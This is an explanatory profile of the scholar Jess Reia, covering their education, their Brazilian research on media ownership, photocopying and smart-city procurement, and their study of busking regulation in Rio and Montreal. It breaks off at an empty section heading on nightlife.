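# Jess Reia: From Media Research in Brazil to Data Science at the University of Virginia

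## Education, posts and present role

Jess Reia is a Brazilian scholar of technology policy, human rights and urban governance. They are an assistant professor of data science and public policy at the University of Virginia (UVA) in Charlottesville, where they help lead the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab. They also hold an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship for 2025 to 2027. Reia trained in public policy and communication studies in Brazil and worked at a law school in Rio de Janeiro from 2011 to 2019. They then held a postdoctoral post at McGill University in Montreal before joining UVA in 2021. Their research has appeared in four languages, and they have worked with governments and civil society organisations in Brazil, Canada and the United States for over a decade.

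Much of this work concerns data about people and cities, and it uses three terms that need defining. *Data governance* means the rules and institutions that decide who collects data, who may use it, and for what. For example, a city that lets a company fix sensors to its lamp posts must decide whether the company may keep the recordings. *Datafication* means turning previously unrecorded activities into data that someone can store and analyse, as those sensors do with a walk across a square. *Data justice* is the study of how fairly institutions count, represent and treat people through data. A survey form with no suitable box for some of the people who must fill it in raises a question of data justice, even if the agency keeps every answer secure.

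### Degrees and work in Brazil

Reia's first degree is a BA in public policy from the University of São Paulo. Its Portuguese name, Gestão de Políticas Públicas, means public policy management, which probably explains why many of their biographies call them a policymaker by training. Reia said in *Meet Professor and Free Culture Activist Jess Reia*, a UVA School of Data Science interview from the time of their arrival in Virginia, that they chose the subject because they liked the idea of working with governments to improve policies and legislation.

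Reia's profile at the UVA School of Data Science lists their degrees without years. Notes in their publications date the two graduate degrees fairly closely. The date of the BA is less certain, but it must have come before the master's research, which began in 2011.

Both of Reia's graduate degrees are in communication studies from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), and Micael Herschmann supervised both. For the master's thesis, Reia studied straight edge in São Paulo between 2011 and 2013. Straight edge is a branch of hardcore punk whose followers give up alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, and Reia had spent many years in the city's hardcore scene. *I've got straight edge* describes a community that revolves around Verdurada, a do-it-yourself festival that a collective of the same name has run since 1996. The festival has bands and political talks, and ends with a free vegan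 dinner. The two years of fieldwork combined participant observation, interviews, a survey and online ethnography.

The article from the thesis deals with ageing and gender in the scene. Several members of the collective told Reia that it was neither sexist nor homophobic. Some women who went to the shows disagreed. One described men who greeted her companions and ignored her, and another said she had taken on a masculine manner to fit in. Reia concluded that there was a clear gap between Verdurada's organisers and the wider punk public.

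UFRJ admitted Reia to the doctorate in 2013, according to *Urban Music Governance* (Reia, 2025), the book that grew out of it. A closing note in *Entre regulações e táticas* (Reia, Herschmann and Fernandes, 2018) dates the thesis to 2013 to 2017 and lists two supervisors, Herschmann and Will Straw, a cultural scholar in Montreal. The thesis was about the regulation of street performance in Rio and Montreal. Reia interviewed artists, public officials, associations and transport operators, attended festivals and talent auditions, and used photographs as a record. The author note to *Os palcos efêmeros da cidade* (Reia, 2017) gives them the title of doctor, so the PhD dates from 2017 at the latest.

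Two publications show why a communication department might study street performance. In *A cidade como palco*, Reia (2014) starts from the idea that urban space is itself a means of communication, one that can carry messages and that people can use to dominate others or build a shared identity. The 2017 article also treats street performance as a communicational practice, because it connects strangers with one another and with the place where they are. On this view, rules about who may perform and where also govern who may communicate in public.

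Throughout both degrees, Reia worked in the same city as a professor and project manager at the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV), where they stayed from 2011 to 2019. The centre is part of the Rio law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private Brazilian teaching and research institution, and studies the legal, social and cultural effects of information and communication technologies. According to CTS-FGV's *Center for Technology and Society*, its topics now include internet governance, data protection, cybersecurity, digital platforms and artificial intelligence, and several of its projects are meant to help regulators as well as produce academic work.

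Reia remembers colleagues from law, economics, anthropology, design, data science, public policy and communication. Reia taught courses on research methods, innovation, intellectual property, and urban data and rights, and worked on projects about media, copyright and smart cities. In 2017 they were also a postdoctoral researcher at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, a post that their later biographies omit.

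Reia has dated their move from Rio to Montreal to 2015, four years before the FGV job ended. The dates are compatible because the 2015 move was a research stay during the doctorate. Reia writes that they won a fellowship that year to do part of the PhD at McGill. According to the book's acknowledgements, FAPERJ, the research foundation of the state of Rio de Janeiro, funded the stay in 2015–16. Dated photographs in the book fit this account, showing performances in Rio in April and May 2015, in Montreal from July 2015 to February 2016, and in Rio again that November. Reia also thanks the FGV centre for almost nine years of work, which rules out a departure in 2015, and describes the 2019 postdoctoral fellowship as an opportunity to return to Montreal.

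### McGill and the Montreal centre

The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation funded that fellowship, which ran from 2019 to 2021. Reia's project, "Data Governance for the 24-Hour City", covered open data, digital rights and public interest advocacy for the urban night. *Jess Reia*, a profile by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, describes the work as a study of datafication and "smart-washing" (a term modelled on "greenwashing") in night-time spaces and their effects on the communities there. The research soon led Reia into policy work. They worked with the City of Montreal on better open data about the night, and served a two-year term on the first Night Council of MTL 24/24, a Montreal nightlife organisation.

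In 2020–21 Reia was also BMO Fellow at McGill's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research on Montreal. In 2021 the centre published a response by Reia and the researcher Ana Brandusescu to the city's public consultation on a charter for digital data. In 2022 it published a volume the two edited on artificial intelligence in cities, in English, French and Spanish. Reia credits the fellowship with deepening their connections with Montreal and its local government.

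### A communication scholar in a data science school

Reia's doctorate is in communication, an unusual background for a data science faculty member. Part of the explanation is that the school was very new when Reia arrived. UVA established it in 2019 with the largest private gift in the university's 200-year history, according to the UVA School of Data Science's job advertisement *Open Rank Professor of Data Science, Tenured / Tenure-Track*. The school then recruited across many fields. Its *School of Data Science Welcomes 14 New Faculty in 2023* reports 11 new faculty in 2022 and 14 in 2023, and the 2023 group's specialities ranged from machine learning, physics and genetics to technology studies and data governance.

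The school also specifically wanted social researchers. Driscoll sent a mailing list of internet researchers an advertisement, *Two positions at U of Virginia School of Data Science*, for an assistant professor focused on "social research for responsible data science", which could include data ethics, open science, fairness, accountability, transparency or equity. The school invited social scientists and humanists to apply, especially those whose work emphasised social justice. The message is undated and nothing links it to Reia's appointment, but the description fits Reia closely.

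Someone who teaches only data ethics and policy at the school is teaching part of its core programme. In another advertisement, the University of Virginia divides the curriculum into domains and seeks candidates who can teach in at least one. The domains include data systems, which covers subjects such as high-performance computing and cloud architectures, and data design, which includes visualisation. Another domain combines data ethics, critical data studies and policy, including privacy and whether a dataset represents the people it is about.

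Reia's research had already been moving towards data. To license street performers, a city must first decide who counts as one, then sort them into categories and keep records. In his foreword to the 2025 book, Straw credits this concern with measurement and classification for much of the book's originality. The UVA profile describes Reia as interested in "the untold stories in our datasets" and in how to bring communities that officials rarely hear into decisions about data policy. Reia came to these questions through the people missing from datasets rather than from the technical side.

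When they joined the school, Reia said responsible data science covers the design, implementation and evaluation of any project that uses data. They wanted the field to go beyond theoretical discussion and examine existing policies, including the harm some of them do. They now teach ethics, governance and policy to future data scientists. Their biographies mention past courses on urban data, digital rights, intellectual property and research methods. These match their FGV teaching so closely that the list may refer mostly to their time in Rio.

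In 2022 Reia was one of the university's research communications fellows, a group of 10 to 12 academics who receive a year of training in presenting their research to the public. The UVA School of Data Science's *Jess Reia Named UVA Research Communications Fellow* listed Reia's fields as science and technology studies, critical data studies, intellectual property, urban governance and night studies. Reia's title has since gained the words "public policy", which appear in the biographies at the lab and at the UVA Batten School, the university's school of public policy, although the lab still lists the School of Data Science as Reia's only formal affiliation.

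### The lab and other current appointments

The Digital Technology for Democracy Lab studies how digital systems affect democratic processes and public institutions, and how technology could strengthen them. UVA's Grand Challenges Research Initiatives fund the lab, and the Karsh Institute of Democracy administers it. According to its *About* page, the lab supports postdoctoral fellows, organises meetings with policymakers and the technology industry, and gives research grants to UVA faculty. Smaller seed grants go up to $15,000 and larger ones up to $40,000. Projects on AI and democracy can receive $50,000, and possibly another $50,000 for a second year. The lab's current subjects include data centre policy, visual misinformation, open-source AI, and digital twins of cities, which are computer models that mirror a real place.

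Reia is one of eight faculty co-leads, who come from quite different parts of the university. The others, according to the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab's *People*, are:

- Lauren Bridges and David Nemer, media studies
- Laurent Dubois, history
- Steven L. Johnson, commerce
- Mona Kasra, digital media design
- Andrew Mondschein, urban and environmental planning
- Mona Sloane, data science and media studies

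Dubois directs the lab but is on sabbatical for 2026–27, and Kasra and Mondschein are co-directing it in the meantime. An older list at the Karsh Institute of Democracy includes Aynne Kokas and Bertrall Ross, who were co-leads from 2023 to 2025. Reia is on both lists.

Outside UVA, Reia is a visiting scholar at East China Normal University in Shanghai and a research associate at Data & Society, an American institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, according to the lab's biography, the most recent available. Older biographies name different institutions, mostly because they are out of date. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Jess Reia*, which announced the 2025 fellowship, listed a visiting post at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, and a non-resident fellowship at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington. The Washington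 fellowship has since ended, as Fudan University's *Jess Reia* dates it to 2024–25.

Live Science's author page, *Jess Reia*, pairs Fudan with Data & Society, so it seems to come from the period in between. The Washington fellowship therefore dropped out before the change of university in Shanghai. Only Data & Society's *Jess Reia* does not fit this order. It uses the looser word "affiliate" and still gives both older posts, most likely because nobody has updated the text. The UVA School of Data Science profile is older still, since it describes the 2025 book as forthcoming and gives it a different title. It also lists Reia as an AI fellow at NewCities, an adviser to Urban AI and a member of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, none of which the lab's biography mentions.

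## Media, copyright and smart cities: the work in Rio de Janeiro

At the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV), Reia studied how people in Brazil obtain news, books and public data, and who can block their access. Reia began with broadcasting and copyright and later studied technology in cities. Funders outside Brazil paid for the larger projects, and Reia wrote almost everything with colleagues.

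### Broadcasting and the internet in 2013

The Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network founded by George Soros, commissioned local researchers to study digital media in 60 countries. Pedro Mizukami, Reia and Joana Varon wrote the Brazilian study, *Mapping Digital Media* (2013), which combines audience and household statistics with an account of ownership, journalism and regulation. They finished it while the street protests of June 2013 were still going on. Independent groups were broadcasting the protests live from smartphones, and the authors judged the established outlets' coverage slower and thinner.

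A few companies had nonetheless dominated Brazilian media for decades. Free-to-air television reached 98.3 per cent of households and was still most people's main source of information, and Globo drew the largest audience every year. Mizukami and colleagues attributed this concentration to weak limits on owning several kinds of media and to the use of broadcast licences as political currency. Many members of Congress owned broadcasting companies, directly or indirectly, so some of the people whose votes reform needed stood to lose from it. The switch to digital television might have let in competitors, but no new free-to-air broadcaster had emerged.

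The internet was a limited counterweight to the established media groups. About 40 per cent of households had access in 2012, with 44 per cent connected in urban areas and 10 per cent in rural ones. Among households with an income below one minimum wage a month, only 7 per cent had access. Brazilians who were online spent far more time on social networks than the world average, but much of what they shared came from the established media groups' websites.

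The report also covers the Marco Civil da Internet, a bill on internet users' rights that the Ministry of Justice had drafted through an online public consultation. The bill was still pending when the report came out, and telecommunications companies were fighting its rules on net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all traffic alike. It became law in 2014. Under the law, an online service is liable for what users post only if it ignores a court order to remove the post. Pressure from Globo kept copyright cases out of this rule, leaving them to a separate reform of copyright law.

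### Photocopies, police raids and shadow libraries

That reform is part of the background to Reia's most detailed study from these years. Mizukami and Reia's "Brazil: The Copy Shop and the Cloud" is a chapter in Karaganis's *Shadow Libraries* (2018), a book about how students in several countries get their reading material. A *shadow library* is an online collection of books or articles shared without the copyright holders' permission. The best known, Sci-Hub and the linked site LibGen, held about fifty million articles by 2016.

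Joe Karaganis coordinated the international project from The American Assembly at Columbia University, and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funded it. Mizukami and Reia ran the Brazilian part. They interviewed about twenty publishers, librarians, booksellers, officials and others, and conducted a student survey and focus groups.

In Brazil, photocopiers mattered more than shadow libraries. A lecturer would leave a folder of readings, known as the *pasta do professor* (professor's folder), at a campus copy shop, and students would pay for copies of what they needed. The practice developed under a 1973 law that let anyone make one full copy of a work for personal, non-profit use.

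In 1998 Congress withdrew that permission after lobbying by the Brazilian Reprographic Rights Association (ABDR), which represents publishers. The new law lets users copy a "small excerpt" once, provided they make the copy themselves, for private use and without profit. A shop that copies whole chapters for everyone on a course is unlikely to meet those conditions.

The ABDR first used the law to sell licences. A copy shop paid R$100 a month plus R$10 per thousand copies, and could copy no more than a tenth of any work. About two thousand institutions had signed up by 2004. Some publishers had formed a rival body that preferred lawsuits and raids. When this group rejoined the ABDR in 2004, the association stopped granting licences. Between late 2004 and October 2005 it filed twenty lawsuits and instigated 150 police raids on copy shops and universities in São Paulo. Police confiscated folders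 at several universities, including the University of São Paulo and FGV.

The more prestigious universities resisted. The University of São Paulo, FGV and the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo adopted internal rules that allowed the folders, copies of chapters and articles, and full copies of books out of print for at least ten years. The Federal University of Rio de Janeiro followed in 2010 after another raid. Some publishers also disliked the new approach. José Castilho, who ran the university press Editora UNESP, told Mizukami and Reia that his press left the ABDR after someone said at a meeting that professors should be handcuffed.

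The ABDR also opposed digital copying. In 2009 a copy shop at the University of São Paulo raised its price by half, to R$0.15 a page. Thiago Cândido, a literature student, and his classmates responded by putting their course readings online and collecting the links on a blog, Livros de Humanas. The blog gave access to 2,496 books and articles and drew more than ten thousand page views a day towards the end. The ABDR sued and won, and by early 2017 no similar student-run collection had replaced it.

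### How students in Rio got their books

Between November 2014 and April 2015, interviewers put more than fifty questions to undergraduates in medicine, communication and law in the city of Rio de Janeiro. They gathered 2,340 responses, in six equal groups, from larger and smaller schools. First-year students were not eligible. The researchers also held one focus group in each field, with between five and eight students. Mizukami and Reia give these figures for students' main source of reading material:

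| Main source | Medicine | Communication | Law | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopies | 38% | 44% | 17% | 33% |
| New books | 24% | 19% | 46% | 30% |
| Downloads | 24% | 29% | 25% | 26% |
| Used books | 4% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 3% | 4% | 6% |

Law students buy more books because changes in legislation make old editions out of date. Several also wanted to build a library to use after graduation. Communication students mostly read excerpts from many different books, which suits photocopying.

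A decade after the raids, almost 86 per cent of students could still copy at least some of their class materials from a professor's folder. 68 per cent did not know how much of a book they could legally copy for study.

About 23 per cent said they got at least 60 per cent of their materials from online sources they believed to be illegal. Mizukami and Reia thought the true figure was probably higher, because many students had not answered and people tend to under-report conduct they think is unlawful. This seems likely, but some students also mistook legal sources for illegal ones, which would inflate the figure. When interviewers asked for examples of illegal sources, students named Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical abstracts.

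Price was the main reason for copying. Twenty-five per cent of students said they could buy 81 to 100 per cent of their materials if copying were impossible, while 38 per cent said they could buy at most 40 per cent. These answers are relevant to an argument that publishers had been making for years. A lawyer for the ABDR had pointed out that the number of copies of university books fell by 44 per cent between 1995 and 2004, even though workers' average income had grown. The ABDR routinely contrasted falling sales with rising student numbers.

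Mizukami and Reia replied that this was too simple, since many students could not afford the books and most still bought some. The survey largely supports them, although the question was hypothetical and students who copy have a reason to give a low answer. The survey is also consistent with part of the publishers' case, since the students who could have bought nearly everything presumably bought less because copies were available.

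The sample covers one city and three fields, and the authors did not generalise from it to all of Brazil. They expected photocopying and unauthorised downloading to be more common outside the large metropolitan areas, where students have less access to legal copies. If so, the Rio figures understate copying among Brazilian students.

Mizukami and Reia concluded that most students would get what they needed one way or another, but that the 1998 law made them and their teachers offenders. They wanted broader exceptions to copyright, with a fair system of collective licensing for uses beyond those exceptions. They also thought the state, which already pays for much of Brazil's academic publishing, should put more of that money into open access. The Ministry of Culture had proposed wider exceptions in 2010, but changes of minister and then the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 halted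 the reform. Reia wrote that by 2021 more than a decade of effort had dissipated.

That judgement comes from the introduction to *Da fotocopiadora à nuvem* ("From the photocopier to the cloud"), a collection of ten chapters on access to educational materials that Reia edited with Pedro Augusto Francisco, Bruna Castanheira de Freitas and Mizukami. The book is the last of three in an IDRC-funded series on how digital technology changed music, audiovisual media and academic publishing.

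In one chapter, Kaizô Beltrão, the statistician who designed the survey sample, and Milena Duchiade, a former bookseller, look at the publishers' side. Revenue from scientific, technical and professional books fell by just over 30 per cent in real terms between 2012 and 2016. But revenue across the book trade also fell by almost 25 per cent between 2008 and 2016, so student copying can hardly be the only cause. The same four editors produced the series' other 2021 volume, *Da televisão ao YouTube*, about influencers, audiences and norms.

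Reia had already written about music on their own. The UVA School of Data Science lists their 2014 article in the internet research journal *First Monday*. "Napster and Beyond" examines how online music can change the way do-it-yourself subcultures make and consume music, a subject close to their master's thesis on straight edge.

### From open data to smart cities

In 2018 Reia published an article with Luca Belli and Marina Barros on the regulation and governance of open government data in Brazil, which public bodies release for anyone to reuse. The article appeared in French in the *Revue française d'administration publique*. By then Belli and Reia were also coordinating a project on smart cities at CTS-FGV, again with money from the Open Society Foundations. Smart cities run services using sensors, networks and data analysis, which they often buy from private companies.

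Supporters of these systems have a reasonable case. Sensors can show officials where traffic has stopped or the air is bad, and let them respond at once. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* (2022) mainly warns about the political risks, but it acknowledges that the systems could make services from heating to waste management more efficient. They could also give residents new ways to take part in local government.

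Rio was a famous example of a smart city. According to Reia and Cruz's *Smart-Washing the City* (2025), the city hired IBM to build an operations centre at a cost of R$14 million. The centre draws on data from more than 30 municipal departments and was meant to monitor the city in real time and predict problems that needed a rapid response. Rio won a World Smart City Award in 2013, but the award came from Fira Barcelona, which organises smart-city trade fairs and so has an interest in the market.

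Reia and Luã Cruz, a researcher at the University of Campinas, are much more sceptical. In *Seeing through the Smart City Narrative* (2021), they describe the smart city as a "corporate-driven narrative" that neglects privacy, data governance and the right to the city. The right to the city is Henri Lefebvre's 1968 idea that all inhabitants should be able to use and shape urban space.

The criticism is mostly about who decides what a city buys and on what terms, and it does not reject the technology itself. In the introduction to *Smart Cities no Brasil* (2021), a collection from the CTS-FGV project, editors Reia and Belli write that improvements are possible if cities respect fundamental rights, act transparently and involve residents. In one chapter, Belli and Danilo Doneda cite Barcelona and Lyon as examples of good practice.

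*Cidades inteligentes no Brasil* (Reia and Cruz, 2023) draws on fieldwork from 2018 to 2021. Reia and Cruz interviewed people in government, business and civil society, filed freedom of information requests, analysed laws and attended three trade fairs. A ticket to the talks at the Curitiba fair cost about R$1,200, more than the monthly minimum wage of R$998. The fair also had a VIP room where mayors and companies could negotiate. The room is evidence of privileged access, but Reia and Cruz did not learn what went on inside, so it does not show that any particular deal was made.

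Their evidence from three cities is stronger. In each, private consultants wrote a "master plan" for smart-city technology:

- **Juazeiro do Norte**, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, turned its plan into law in 2018. A consultancy called SPIn had approached the city with the idea. The city held no public consultation, and the plan does not mention privacy or data protection. Almost five years later, the city had still not carried out the planned projects.
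- **Salvador** awarded a consortium R$4.5 million for a plan. The city launched it in May 2022 but had not released the text when Reia and Cruz submitted their article.
- **Vitória** hired the Smart City Business America Institute without a competitive tender. The same institute runs one of the trade fairs.

The three suppliers have shareholders in common. Reia and Cruz see this as a coordinated business, and their 2025 article explains how it can lead to privatisation. A plan prepares the way for local rules that let companies run digital services and exploit the data. A public-private partnership may then give one company control of a city's cameras, apps or public wifi for decades. They call the process "smart-washing" because the smart label makes privatisation look like modernisation.

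The argument is plausible, but the authors chose these three cities because consultants were leading the planning there, and three cases cannot show how common the pattern is in a country with more than 5,000 municipalities. The research is about how cities acquire technology and does not measure whether services such as traffic control improved.

National policy was more open to the public. *Brazilian Smart Cities From Principle to Practice* (Simao and Santos, 2022) describes the Brazilian Charter for Smart Cities, which the Ministry of Regional Development prepared in 2019 and 2020. The ministry held three rounds of consultation and heard from more than two hundred civil society stakeholders. The charter's 163 recommendations cover inequality and data privacy as well as technology. The consultation shows that public participation was feasible, although mayors can ignore the charter's recommendations.

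Reia and Cruz also describe how civil society groups fought back, especially against facial recognition. A São Paulo court ruled against ViaQuatro, the company that runs one of the city's metro lines, for capturing images of passengers as they looked at advertisements. The courts later suspended a facial recognition system on three other lines. In June 2022 more than fifty left-wing legislators introduced state and municipal bills to ban the technology in public spaces. Reia and Cruz acknowledge that these efforts had not yet kept pace with how quickly cities were installing the technology.

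Reia and Cruz draw openly on their own advocacy in writing about these campaigns, and Cruz's contact address in the 2025 article is at Idec, a consumer institute that took part in the metro cases. They also acknowledge that some digital rights groups have long depended on money from technology companies and private foundations, and they believe this money influences what the groups campaign about. They call for independent funding for civil society, journalists and academics, controls on lobbying, and better training for local officials. Such training is badly needed, since thousands of municipalities had not taken even the first steps to comply with Brazil's data protection law years after it came into force in 2020.

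## Street music and nightlife in Rio and Montreal

Rio's operations centre was collecting data on the city day and night, but the city government had no count of its buskers, people who perform in streets, squares or metro stations for voluntary payment. In *Urban Music Governance*, Reia asks how cities regulate busking when they have hardly measured it, and what performers gain or lose when somebody does measure it.

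Reia's abstract for the book mentions a decade of fieldwork in Rio and Montreal. The book dates the fieldwork to 2013–2018, and Reia kept following policy changes afterwards, so the decade presumably includes both. Reia worked in Portuguese, French and English. They had almost no statistics to start from and had to look for data elsewhere. Their short essay *The Right to the City* lists some of what they found: police reports of noise complaints in Victorian London, travellers' descriptions of 19th-century France, news articles about metro musicians, and numbers of permits.

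Reia acknowledges that these sources are biased. Street musicians rarely wrote their own history, so much of the surviving record comes from people who wanted them gone. Interviews with performers help correct this in the chapters on the present, but Reia could not interview performers from earlier centuries.

### Counting and regulating buskers

Reia distinguishes between people who call themselves buskers, people whom a law or association treats as buskers, and people who use the street temporarily, perhaps to rehearse between jobs. One musician can belong to several of these groups, and many also play at weddings, in bars or in concert halls. Two careful counts of buskers in the same city could therefore produce very different totals, depending on the definition used.

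Reia argues that regulation can recognise and protect street performance, but can also exclude people. In Boston, for example, a troubadour named Stephen Baird rediscovered in the 1970s an 1878 law that let the city license street performers but barred them from taking payment. He got the law changed in 1973 so that licensed musicians could accept donations, but the new rules left other performers outside the licensing system.

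People who wanted fewer buskers have also used numbers to make their case. In 1864 Michael Thomas Bass, a brewer and member of parliament, published a collection of letters in support of his bill against street music in London. Under the existing law, only a householder could ask musicians to leave, and only for a reason such as illness in the house. The police could act only if an officer saw the offence. The mathematician Charles Babbage sent Bass a tally of 165 interruptions in 90 days by organ players, brass bands and monkeys.

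Babbage's tally measured his own annoyance and left out the neighbours who enjoyed the music. Lord Fermoy made much the same point in Parliament, arguing that people would not pay the bands if they disliked them. He added that drays full of beer barrels were a nuisance too, even with the name "Bass" on them. Parliament eventually passed a modified version of the bill. Reia notes that Bass's book was important in getting it through, but that the law did little to clear London of street musicians.

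### The census in Rio

A century and a half later, street performers in Rio did their own count. Their dispute with the city began in 2009, when Mayor Eduardo Paes launched "Shock of Order", a policing campaign that affected street vendors, homeless people and performers. Playing in a square was not a crime, but no law clearly allowed it either, so whether performers could play depended largely on which officer came by.

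The city offered the performers a decree, but they refused it because the next mayor could cancel it. A city councillor named Reimont introduced a bill instead, which Mayor Paes vetoed. The performers then invited Paes to the headquarters of Tá na Rua, a street theatre group that Amir Haddad founded in the 1980s. According to Reimont, the mayor expected 10 or 15 artists and found more than 300. Paes withdrew his objection, and the bill became Law 5.429 of 5 June 2012, known as the Street Performer's Law.

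Under the law, artists do not need permission to perform in open public spaces. They must tell the district administration when they plan to perform, leave room for traffic and pedestrians, and perform without a stage. A performance can last up to four hours and must end by 10 p.m. Artists may accept donations and sell CDs, books and paintings.

Tá na Rua ran the census later, in 2014, during the first Carioca Festival of Public Art, a three-month event that opened on 15 January with city funding. The census is an example of *citizen-generated data*, which people collect about themselves or their surroundings, as opposed to data gathered by a state or company. The performers told Reia that the government listens only to numbers. According to a bulletin from their meeting of 20 January, they wanted to show the authorities how many they were and how varied their work was.

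The census collected more than 750 names in a couple of weeks. The festival's final report lists 760 entries (160 individual artists and 600 groups). Tá na Rua later claimed to have mapped over 4,000 artists, the only figure in Reia's essay. The two numbers would be compatible if the groups averaged between six and seven members. But the organisers never published their method and had no set criteria for who counted as a busker. Reia could get hardly any details beyond the names, and found the census a sensitive topic with Haddad.

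In the essay, Reia writes that the work paid off, as the artists got the law, public funding and a festival. The dates in the book show that the census came too late to have caused most of this. The performers celebrated the law's first anniversary on 5 June 2013, months before the census began. The city had also agreed to fund the first festival in 2013. At most, the census could have helped the performers get money for the later festivals in 2015 and 2016, and even there its effect is hard to separate from their constant lobbying. The 2016 festival was smaller, and the city never created the public art department that the performers wanted.

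Organising by performers explains the law much better. It also protected the law in 2015, when a councillor proposed restricting performances to places with no homes nearby, which would have ruled out almost the whole city. Performers mobilised overnight and occupied the council during the vote, and the council shelved the bill in 2017.

Haddad wanted people to think of street performance as "public art", a free service to residents that deserved public money. The first festival received R$1,083,000 for four groups. The city's culture secretary told a newspaper that Tá na Rua would receive about a million reais a year for four years, but Haddad replied publicly that the money was for three months.

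Reia sympathises with the performers but has reservations about the movement. The law protects performers but not street vendors, who face the same police. Artists with no connection to Tá na Rua also risked having little say in policies that its members negotiated. The law did not end performers' trouble with the police. In 2017 the musician Wagner José told Reia that everyone still had to "carry the law", on paper or on a phone.

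### Permits and auditions in Montreal

In Montreal, the rules came mostly from the borough of Ville-Marie, which covers the city centre and is the only borough that issues permits to buskers. From 2008 to 2018, anyone who did not belong to a professional association had to audition for a permit. A committee gave up to 25 points each for technique, variety, originality and presentation, and the pass mark was 70. Guylaine Girard, who ran the system, told Reia that about 70 per cent of candidates passed. She said the borough needed permits to tell artists from beggars, because its rules prohibited soliciting money in public.

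The auditions took place during business hours, which was difficult for people with day jobs. Only citizens and permanent residents could get an annual permit. In 2017 a new applicant paid C$55 to open a file and C$150 for the permit. Caroline, an immigrant and single mother, told Reia that she had gone a year without renewing her permit because she could not afford it. The borough dropped the auditions in 2018, reportedly because the committee cost too much, but performers still need a permit.

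Musicians disagreed about the system. FX Liagre, who plays in the metro, thought Montreal was probably one of the best places for buskers because they did not have to rely on arbitrary decisions there. Lucas, from the band Street Meat, found the rules confusing and thought musicians should have resisted them. The borough had told his band that its permit was valid across the island, but police in a neighbouring borough said it was not. He once received a ticket despite having a valid permit, because he was playing with people who had none and refused to identify themselves.

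The permits at least produced some official data. Ville-Marie issued 134 to street musicians in 2015 and 164 in 2016. Nobody had published these numbers, and Reia got the first set on a sticky note during an interview. The figures are a poor measure of how many people play in the street, because the 22 per cent increase could mean either that there were more musicians or that more of the existing ones applied.

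Official approval did not guarantee money either. The Lachine Street Theatre Festival, held well outside the centre, received C$10,000 a year from the city, but its main sponsor was Loto-Québec, the provincial lottery agency. In 2016 Lucie Lamoureux of Loto-Québec told Reia that the festival was beautiful but the agency would no longer sponsor it. The performers moved around so much that few visitors noticed the sponsor's name, and the agency preferred large events that might bring adults to its casinos.

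### Disobedience in the metro

Montreal's metro opened in 1966, and for more than a decade buskers played there illegally. One of them, Grégoire Dunlevy, was a single father of two who faced up to C$1,600 in fines from three tickets. In December 1982 he started a petition, and he and other musicians gathered over a thousand signatures. The French version of the rules prohibited people from "operating" a musical instrument, and the musicians' legal aid lawyer won the case by arguing that people operate a machine but play an instrument. Dunlevy gave Reia this account more than 30 years later.

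The musicians formed an association in 1983 and negotiated with the transport agency over where they could play. Signs showing a lyre now mark the permitted spots. A new association followed in 2009, and in 2012 it worked with the agency to set up a programme called Étoiles du Métro ("Metro Stars"). Musicians who pass an audition and pay an annual fee can reserve the best places. At the time of the fieldwork, everyone else had to sign up on paper lists at the other spots. Some got up very early to do so, and the lists often disappeared.

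In Rio the conflict was more violent, and the Street Performer's Law did not protect musicians on trains. In August 2015 a security guard punched the flautist Carlos Adriano Oliveira in the face and dragged him by the feet at Botafogo station. MetrôRio, the private company that runs the metro, said it had dismissed the guard. A musicians' collective, Coletivo AME, began archiving police records and videos of such attacks.

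Here too the two sides argued over numbers. The state culture department recommended surveying passengers, but MetrôRio resisted. It said 62 per cent of interactions on its social media pages were criticisms of musicians playing in the cars. The company gave no sample or method, and members of the collective who went through its Facebook page could not find that many complaints. A proper survey could have settled the matter. MetrôRio had a reasonable safety argument, since musicians in a crowded car can block the way or drown out announcements. New York also bans performances inside its subway cars, although they happen anyway.

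MetrôRio's own schemes were not very attractive to musicians. In 2014 it proposed one in which they would have to audition, could play only original or public-domain songs, would not be paid and could not pass the hat. It cancelled this after protests. Another, Palco Carioca ("Carioca Stage"), began in 2016 with three stations and had twelve by 2022. Musicians need a Brazilian taxpayer number to register, which excludes undocumented immigrants and many travelling players. A state law of September 2018 allowed performances inside the cars, but that provision lasted only nine months, and musicians went back to playing there without permission.

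Disobedience led to a settlement in Montreal and to continuing conflict in Rio. Reia attributes the difference to context, policy and the lack of public data. Data seems the least important of these, because Montreal's musicians won in court without a census, in a case over the meaning of a verb. Their victory gave them a legal position to bargain from, which musicians in Rio never had for long.

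### Reception and the risks of being counted

Georgina Flores Mercado, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, reviewed the book in October 2025, having read and presented it at the invitation of a network of night researchers. Her *Reseña del libro* (2025) is almost entirely favourable. She praises the book's historical depth and its sensitivity to people whom institutions ignore or see only in a negative light, and considers it a leading work in its field. Will Straw, whom Reia thanks in the book as a mentor and friend, calls it the best study to date of Montreal's street musicians in his foreword. Alex Hallbom, a planner in British Columbia, hosted an episode on the book for the New Books Network, *Jess Reia, "Urban Music Governance"*.

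Flores Mercado agrees that better figures would help governments design cultural policy, but she warns that Spanish colonial rulers and the modern states that followed used censuses to control people. She also points out that communities have used censuses to defend themselves. Purépecha musicians in Mexico called for one after the authorities failed to consult them properly before UNESCO listed their traditional song as heritage.

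Reia shares this concern. Flores Mercado paraphrases Reia as saying that when demographic data on informal workers exists, its purpose is surveillance and control. Reia's own claim is more cautious. They say attempts to count such workers can lead to more surveillance and restrictive laws, as has happened with street vendors. They write that visibility "might not always be desirable, safe or possible", and are especially worried about facial recognition in public spaces. A city can present such cameras as progress, much like the smart-washing that Reia and Cruz described in Brazil.

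Reia suggests, as a starting point, a balance between official numbers, data that communities collect themselves, and technologies that do no harm. This is sensible but rather general, and the Rio census shows how difficult it is in practice. Tá na Rua gave its findings to the mayor, the councillors and the culture department, part of the same government whose officers had been harassing performers. The performers took on some of the risk of being visible, but outsiders could not verify the resulting figure because they could not check the method.

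### The city after dark

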